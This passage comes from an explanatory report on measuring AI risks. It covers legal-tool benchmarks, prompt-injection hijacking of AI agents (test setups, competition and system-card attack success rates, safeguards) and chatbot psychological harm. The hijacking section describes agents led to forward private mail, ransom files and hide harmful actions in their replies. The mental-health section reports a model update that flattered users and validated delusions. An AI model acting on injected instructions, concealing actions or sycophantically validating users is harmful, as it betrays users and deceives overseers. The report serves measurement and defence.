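A shared benchmark should start from real questions asked by lawyers and the public. The companies could supply anonymised samples from their logs, and an independent body could add difficult questions and report the results for each set separately. That would help settle the dispute over the 42% and 90% figures. The body would also have to keep the questions secret, and to update the answers because a new court ruling can suddenly make a correct answer wrong.

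The results should show correct, wrong and declined answers separately, so that readers can choose their own denominator and penalty. They should also separate invented sources from real sources that don't support the claim, and include lawyers' results on the same questions. Each result needs a date and a product version, because Magesh and colleagues noticed the tools' answers changing even during their study.

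Testing will become more expensive as the tools improve. Reliably distinguishing a tool that gets 5% of questions wrong from one that gets 4% wrong would take several thousand questions. Lawyers would have to grade long answers to all of them, or at least check a sample of automated grades.

Getting companies to take part may be the hardest part of setting up a shared benchmark. LexisNexis restricts automated access to its tool, so outsiders can't easily run thousands of questions without its permission. In 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both said they were willing to work with others on benchmarks, but neither took part in the Vals AI test a year later. At least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). A shared benchmark should therefore require companies to agree to publication before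 they see their scores. Large law firms could probably bring this about by refusing to buy tools without published results.

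## Attacks on AI agents through the text they read

An AI agent is a language model with tools for tasks such as sending email or editing files, and it may act before anyone has checked its work. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions into a web page, message or file that an agent will read, and the agent acts on them as if its user had written them. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox in which one email contains instructions to forward private messages to a stranger.

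Researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. It differs from the jailbreaks in AILuminate's test because the user is the victim rather than the attacker, and the agent's summary of the inbox may look normal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that the weakness comes from the way developers build agents. An agent usually receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one combined input, with no clear separation between what it should obey and what it should only read.

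Developers now publish attack success rates for their models. A reported rate of 1% can change greatly with the attacker's effort, the number of tries, the choice of tasks and the definition of success.

### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an agent running on the October 2024 model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings, such as an office and a bank, that researchers at ETH Zurich had built. In each test, the agent gets a legitimate task, and the material it reads contains a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

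The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that the attacks would not be fitted to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new ones also worked in the other simulated settings.

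Both tests used the same model. It resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor did, so a benchmark of those attacks mostly measured its resistance to past attacks rather than new ones. Models have since become far more resistant, but new attacks have had the same effect on models from 2026.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. They included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program and, the most elaborate, copying a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. As with the mushroom apps, the average is a poor guide to danger, because losing the files does far more harm than sending the email.

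### The arithmetic of repeated tries

When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. An attacker who can try again cheaply needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But an average of 1% can also mean that the attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the others, so repeating it on the same task makes no difference.

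| How the 1% arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 1% chance per try | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| A tenth of tasks have a 10% chance per try, the others none | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| A hundredth of tasks always succeed, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success on all five tasks, at least one of 25 tries would have succeeded almost every time. CAISI's rate after 25 tries was only 80%, which means that some tasks were much more resistant than others. Testers therefore have to run the repeated tries, because they can't calculate the rate for many tries from the rate for one.

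How many tries a real attacker gets depends on the situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that repeated attempts on one target make detection more likely, but that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes and hijack every agent it works on. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding against each agent, sending it to a million inboxes would hijack about a thousand agents, each after a single attempt.

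### The public competition of 2025

A public competition can bring in many more attackers than a government laboratory employs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one where people attacked 22 models in March and April 2025. Later that year, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition devoted to indirect prompt injection, with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that at least one attack succeeded against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

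In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded whether the agent's final reply concealed it. The second check makes sense because users often read only the final reply, but it changes the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment check. Opus 4.5 took it in about 2% of attempts, and about a quarter of those passed. Gemini's attack success rate was 17 times as high as Opus's with the concealment check, but would be about 8 times as high without it.

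The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could experiment freely and asked for a verdict only when they chose to submit an attempt, which they did 67,634 times. They succeeded in 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. A company that wants to give an agent access to customer accounts should probably pay more attention to the 35%, because a criminal can reuse an attack that works.

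Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real attackers have, including the agent's conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single exchange. The bound holds for attackers of similar skill, but better attackers could exceed it. A small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results, so the rates might have been quite different if a few of them had not taken part or a few more had joined.

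After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most vulnerable model in the competition, and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The rates are much higher than in the competition because the replay left out attempts that had failed against every model.

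### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure that quantity accurately.

A study of jailbreaks on a Llama 2 model from 2023 failed the first condition. It reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. But the first method effectively got 392 tries at each harmful request and needed one success, while the second got a single try. Even with a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time, so the difference doesn't show that the first method is better.

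Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated a set of plain requests 50 times each on a smaller Llama 2 model, using a setting that makes its responses more varied. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 sophisticated methods, though with a different judge. These models are outdated, but comparing one try with many would be just as misleading for current models.

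The second condition can be violated when the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, makes errors. False alarms by AILuminate's graders make systems look more alike, but a judge that makes different errors on different systems can make them look different when they aren't.

Suppose attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. On system A, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On system B, it catches 90% of successful attacks but wrongly counts 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. B looks less safe than A, although they are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

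Tests of agents have an advantage over tests of a model's answers because a program can check whether an agent sent a file to a particular address, while people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The test items can still be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities in one set of supposedly harmful requests and found that a model could answer nine of them without clearly violating OpenAI's policy.

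### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's are unusually detailed about prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that in the February card, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of agents that operate a computer screen use 14 scenarios, so the figures probably depend on very few tasks.

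Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen tries, attacks on most models from other developers succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. The single-try rate of 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be between about 0.02% and 0.16%.

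This benchmark replays old attacks, so the card also includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan has also trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks. The safeguards in the last column are programs that inspect outside material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

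| Model (with extended thinking) | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

The attack success rate for Opus 5 rose from 3% to 91% on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but worse against the stronger one. Fable 5.1 with safeguards did best of all, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

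Anthropic considers this test much more permissive to attackers than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for testing. That is a fair reason not to treat 91% as a forecast, but it offers less reassurance, since criminals can also buy access to a popular product and practise on it.

The Fable 5.1 figures also include results from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives any request that a filter suspects involves hacking. The stronger attacker succeeded only through Opus 4.8 and failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 received, so this result doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is almost immune. The combined rate for both models is more useful to a buyer, as long as their product has the same filter and fallback.

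In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 3.77% for indirect ones after an August update, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reported 97.13% robustness against indirect attacks, which means 2.87% of them succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If tries were independent and all tasks equally vulnerable, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries.

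Anthropic's 0.1% and OpenAI's 2.87% are not directly comparable because the attacks and tasks were different. Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a common test, and other developers use it, including Reflection, which describes it in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But Anthropic says that Gray Swan tested the Claude models with general filters and without special protection against prompt injection, while other companies' public services may include such protection. Attacks from a competition also tend to work best on the models that participants were attacking, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison.

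A company can also choose which result to emphasise. The summary of Anthropic's June card highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Outside researchers argued that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises their case. Both claims can be true, because a model can improve on one test while getting worse on another.

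Security vendors have the opposite incentive, because a high attack success rate helps to sell protection, just as a low one helps to sell a model. PromptArmor advertises leading attack success rates on models from every major provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks. Vendors and model developers can both influence the rate without being dishonest, by choosing harder or easier tasks. An official method could limit that choice, but in January 2026 CAISI was still asking the public for ways to measure the security of agents, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

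### Severity scores and counts of flaws

Security teams usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to help decide which software flaws to fix first. The score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether the attack needs special access or a user's cooperation, and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. This works reasonably well for a faulty line of code in a particular version of a program, because the attack usually works once the conditions are right, and a patch removes the flaw.

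Prompt injection fits this scheme poorly. An attack may work once in fifty tries, and a new safeguard may reduce that to once in five hundred without removing the weakness. The damage also depends on what the agent has permission to do. In the CAISI tests, attacks could trick the same model into sending a harmless email or helping with extortion, so a single score for the model would be meaningless. A finished product is easier to score. Cross notes that EchoLeak, an attack that could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user, received an entry in the standard public catalogue of flaws.

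OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has drafted a scoring system for AI agents. In an early version from 2025, the assessor rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, and averages the result with the flaw's CVSS score before adjusting for known attacks. The score therefore reflects what the agent can do, which CVSS largely ignores. But averaging can lower a flaw's score even though the flaw is no less serious. For example, a flaw that scores 9 on CVSS, in a simple agent that scores 3 on the new features, gets a 6 before the adjustment. Testers would still need to report how often the attack works.

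Counting flaws is no easier than scoring them. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A catalogue could reasonably list these as one flaw, nine, 21 or 63.

Even for ordinary software, the number of known flaws is a poor guide to risk, because attackers exploit only a small share of them. That share can also mislead. If researchers with AI tools record 20,000 flaws one year and 40,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% in both years, the share stays the same while the number of exploited flaws doubles from 200 to 400. To assess its own risk, a security team should count the exploited flaws in the software it uses and measure how long it takes to fix them.

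### Continuous security testing

A bank retests its loan model when applicants or outcomes change. A company with an AI agent has another reason to retest, because attackers can improve while the agent and its users stay the same. The stronger version of Shade made the earlier results for Opus 5 obsolete, although Opus 5 had not changed.

A company should also retest an agent after giving it a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a different filter, since any of these can alter what an attack achieves. Some changes are easy to miss. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had labelled some runs in earlier system cards "without thinking" when the models were using extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed. On the corrected coding tests with the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5's rate was 19% with thinking and 40% without it. A company therefore needs to record the full configuration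 with every result.

Testers have to renew the attacks as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists repeated rounds of Gray Swan's competition, in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on finished agent products. After each competition, Gray Swan can remove duplicates and add the attacks that work on several models to its benchmark. The latest update to Anthropic's results added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

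Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks private but gives each developer the ones that worked on its models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a better score on those attacks may not carry over to new ones. Replacing the attacks with new ones solves that problem but makes progress harder to see, since a higher attack success rate could come from a weaker model or from better attacks. Testers can tell which by running the old and new attacks on the same models for one round, as Anthropic did with the two versions of Shade.

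A pass should therefore come with a date and a description of what the testers tried. In Anthropic's tests of agents that use a web browser, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with the strongest safeguards switched on. By the rule of three, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below about 0.3%. But the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well Fable 5.1 with those safeguards would resist someone who spent a few weeks attacking it directly.

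## Psychological harm from chatbots

A chatbot can harm its user even when nobody is attacking it. It can encourage a delusion, agree with a despairing person that nothing will improve, or gradually take the place of friends. This harm may build up over many conversations that each look harmless. It also happens in the user's mind and daily life, which the company can't observe.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

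On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. Tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI had discussed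 the risk and was researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but it hadn't made that work part of its launch process.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this problem. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable responses. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them did well. A more independent metric would be how often the model's answer moves towards the user's opinion when that opinion is added to the question.

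OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block a release if proxy measurements or testers' impressions suggest a problem, even when the A/B results look good. This is sensible, but testers will often disagree about whether a model's behavior seems wrong. OpenAI could record their warnings before each launch and check later how often they were right.

### Estimating how many users are in distress

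Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many users show signs of serious problems.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, and the message figure in the second row also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Gizmodo converted the 0.07% into about 560,000 people a week, which assumes 800 million users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, so the same rate would now mean at least 630,000 people.

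To produce such figures, OpenAI first writes a taxonomy, which is a detailed guide to the signs of each problem and to good and bad responses. Outside clinicians review the definitions. An automated system then flags conversations that seem to match them, and OpenAI estimates the totals.

Clinicians also rated the model's responses, and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. If half the responses were undesirable, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 71–77% would be about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians were rating the chatbot's behaviour, so these figures don't show whether they would agree on which users were psychotic or suicidal.

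*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to that question. Three people judged whether users' messages endorsed a delusion, and their agreement was 0.53 on a similar scale. A language model found 80% of the messages that most of the raters considered delusional, but a third of the messages it flagged were false alarms.

### Correcting a rare-event estimate

Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania among users is 0.07%, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million users, it would give these results:

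| | True cases | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 999 | 1,559 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 998,301 | 998,441 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 0.16% of users, more than twice the true rate, and only 36% of the flagged users are true cases. As with the sepsis alarm, false alarms outnumber correct ones because the condition is rare.

If the error rates are known, the correction used for AILuminate's jailbreak grader can recover the true rate. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1% from both the flagged rate and the sensitivity, then dividing, gives (0.00156 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), which is 0.07%. But a tiny mistake about the specificity changes the answer completely:

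| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.13% |
| 99.90% | 0.07% |
| 99.85% | 0.007% |
| 99.80% | Below zero |

The correction is unstable because it subtracts one small number from another of similar size. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected rate would rise only to 0.09%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, clinicians would have to assess about 96,000 people who don't have the condition.

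Having clinicians review a sample of flagged users would be easier. If they confirm 36%, then about 0.056% of all users (36% of 0.16%) are correctly flagged. Dividing this by the sensitivity gives 0.07% again. But the sensitivity is still hard to establish, because only about one in 7,100 unflagged users is a missed case. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain one or two. The clinicians would also be judging from chats alone.

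OpenAI did not publish its classifier's error rates or say whether it had corrected the 0.07% for them. If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, or false alarms alone would exceed the total. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures, and that later figures may not be comparable. A rise to 0.10% next year could therefore result from a change to the classifier alone.

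### Prevalence, cause and response

Even a perfectly accurate prevalence figure would show only how many distressed people use a chatbot, not whether it makes them worse or how well it responds to them. A chatbot that helps suicidal people might attract more of them, and so have a higher prevalence of suicidal users than one that drives them away.

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those with severe psychological distress. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Congress's audit agency (GAO), reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, and that the FDA has not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

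### Trials of dependence and wellbeing

Measuring whether chatbots harm people psychologically requires a comparison group. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation.

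In one trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their initial scores. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for dependence. Participants chose how long to talk, so increasing loneliness could have led to heavier use instead of the reverse. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether using one is better or worse than not doing so.

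Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered an open-weight model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

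The warmer versions increased separation distress, meaning sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. But they had no detectable effect on emotional health, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations (SD) and a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. People assigned to discuss emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD.

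Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more person showed this pattern. When the warmer version was combined with emotional topics, there was one additional case for every 11 people. The pattern could be a useful early indicator, though it is based on people's ratings and is not a diagnosis.

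The trial also suggests why a short A/B test can mislead. Participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but just 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

In a November 2026 trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group, about enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 46th percentile. Participants also saw more people in person, but their mood and broader wellbeing did not detectably change. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues for help instead.

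The result is plausible but not very secure. Participants knew which group they were in, and 86% of the two-week group finished the trial compared with 74% of the one-day group. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for the difference in dropouts, but the people who left could still have differed in ways nobody measured. They also chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, so the trial could have missed a smaller change in wellbeing.

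Other trials find benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to a wellbeing chatbot reported more positive feelings after six weeks than students without it (a difference of 0.33 standard deviations), and their loneliness fell faster. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* found that both a therapy chatbot and ChatGPT reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks, compared with no treatment.

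The pooled evidence is less certain. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and estimated a reduction in depressive symptoms of 0.46 SD, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a clearer reduction of 0.43 SD among adolescents and young adults. The effect was most reliable for chatbots that select prepared replies and was not statistically significant for generative chatbots alone.

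These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare chatbots with different alternatives. A therapy chatbot can be better than no treatment even if a general assistant slightly reduces contact with friends. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person. Someone with nobody to text might still be better off with the companion.

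### Rare and severe harm

None of these trials could measure rare, catastrophic harm. If 2,000 people used a chatbot for a month and none became psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three, or 1.35 million of 900 million users. Trials may also exclude the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons.

Case reports can reveal psychological harm from chatbots but not how common it is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from users, relatives and others. Delusions were present in 55% of the accounts, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the belief. Four accounts mentioned a death by suicide. About a third of the 185 mentioned previous mental illness, although only 6% mentioned previous psychosis. The accounts came from a survey about harm, so the 55% figure can't be applied to users in general.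 They also can't show who would have become ill without the chatbot.

A company could get better evidence by releasing an update to a random half of its users first, then surveying volunteers from both halves about their mental health for several months. With hundreds of thousands of volunteers, it could detect fairly rare effects. The study would need consent, independent oversight and a rule for stopping early, since it would test whether the product hurts people.

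### Analysing conversations without reading them

Chatbot companies already hold far more conversations than any trial could collect, but those conversations contain some of the most private things people write. In a privacy-preserving analysis, automated classifiers label the conversations and researchers see only the totals. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes what was then the largest study of ChatGPT use. According to Zhao and colleagues, it covered about 1.1 million conversations, and only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

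A low share of messages about mental health doesn't contradict the surveys in which a third of users seek emotional support, because those few messages can come from a large number of people. Someone who asks for 49 recipes and then describes a panic attack counts as one of those users in a survey, but only 2% of that person's messages are about mental health.

Unless someone reads the conversations, nobody can catch labelling errors, such as a user who was drafting a novel being labelled as suicidal. The logs also don't record what happens to users afterwards. A distressed user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital.

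Researchers can link conversations to outcomes if users consent. OpenAI and MIT obtained explicit consent to analyse individual participants' data for their joint trial (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). Researchers can also check self-reports against usage logs. In one trial, participants went without chatbots for either one day or two weeks. Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did, but the usage data that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

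However, volunteers may be unusual. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied chats from a small group of people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and warns against using its list of behaviours to identify delusional conversations. Its automated labels were also unreliable for some behaviours. For example, the labelling model's agreement with the human majority was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

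### Tests of how chatbots respond

The chatbot's response is the easiest part to test, because evaluators can write the user's side of the conversation. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses to signs of psychosis, mania or delusions rose from 27% to 93% after an October 2025 update. For emotional reliance, it rose from 51% to 98%. Language models graded the responses.

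OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the old model's low scores. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult mental health conversations found that GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o, a smaller improvement than in these tests. OpenAI has since released newer models, so none of these figures describes the current ChatGPT. OpenAI has also made emotional reliance and mental health emergencies part of its standard tests for future models.

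Many older safety benchmarks count refusals, but a refusal can be the wrong response to someone in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) instead tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and approved criteria for a good reply in each conversation. The median model met 71% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88%.

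Almost all the models avoided harmful statements and moralising. They did worse at calming users and referring them to help. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step, such as naming a specific crisis service. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some route to human help.

Clinicians' agreement on the criteria was 0.64, considerably higher than among the three psychiatrists whose ratings barely agreed. Narrow questions, such as whether a reply names a crisis line, are probably easier to agree on than whether it is "safe". But Rein and colleagues have only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. They also know that models score lower in longer conversations, but not at which turns the replies go wrong, because they couldn't get reliable clinical labels for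 individual turns.

A benchmark that tests only the model can also miss what a company adds to its product, such as a companion's personality. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), from Singapore's government and the research group FAR.AI, therefore tested public products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They had a language model play six suicidal characters in 960 conversations of 20 turns each, and used a second model to identify harmful behaviour, such as validating hopelessness or discouraging human contact. The second model found an average of 15.1 instances per conversation with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots.

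GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did much better, averaging 2.1 and 1.4, but nearly half of each model's conversations still contained at least one harmful instance. That last figure is hard to interpret because a small rate of grading errors could produce a similar one. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless replies, independently, it would flag at least one reply in 46% of harmless 20-reply conversations. Six experts approved the grader's definitions, but their approval doesn't show how accurately the grader applied them. The gap between the companion apps and the safest chatbots is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

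Independence is another problem. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* checked VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, against the ratings of six clinicians, all employed by the mental health company Spring Health. Advocacy groups run tests too. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk in October after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

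The largest gap is in tests for harm that develops slowly. Even a 20-turn conversation can't show whether someone stops seeing friends over six months. Rein and colleagues' benchmark comes with 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one model misbehave. They succeeded in 18, most often by drawing the model into sycophancy. This shows that such failures are possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

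### What the new laws require

US states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, often defining them broadly enough to include general assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced this year. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the others take effect in 2027.

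All twelve require companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, and some require them to publish it. Oregon's law calls for clinical best practices when a user remains suicidal after receiving a referral. Hawaii's requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but clinicians and researchers haven't agreed on such a method for chats.

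A published protocol describes what a company intends to do, but not how often it works. The number of crisis referrals rises when more users are suicidal, when the classifier becomes more sensitive or when it produces more false alarms. Regulators who ask for this number should also ask for the number of active users, the classifier's measured error rates and the date of its last change. Without this information, the law could make a company look more dangerous because it is better at noticing suicidal users.

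## Misuse of AI for biological weapons

No one is known to have caused an epidemic with the help of AI, so nobody can estimate this risk from past cases. Waiting for that data would mean waiting for the first attack, and an engineered epidemic could kill millions of people.

The absence of attacks so far is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, even 50 years without one would only show that the annual probability is below about 6%, and only if conditions had stayed the same. If AI has recently made attacks easier, the earlier years are a poor guide to the current risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on biological attacks have to reason about events that haven't happened, without the decades of incident records available to experts on cyberattacks.

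### Four proxies for an unprecedented harm

Researchers use four main proxies. Those further down the table are closer to the harm, but they take longer to produce or rest on more judgement.

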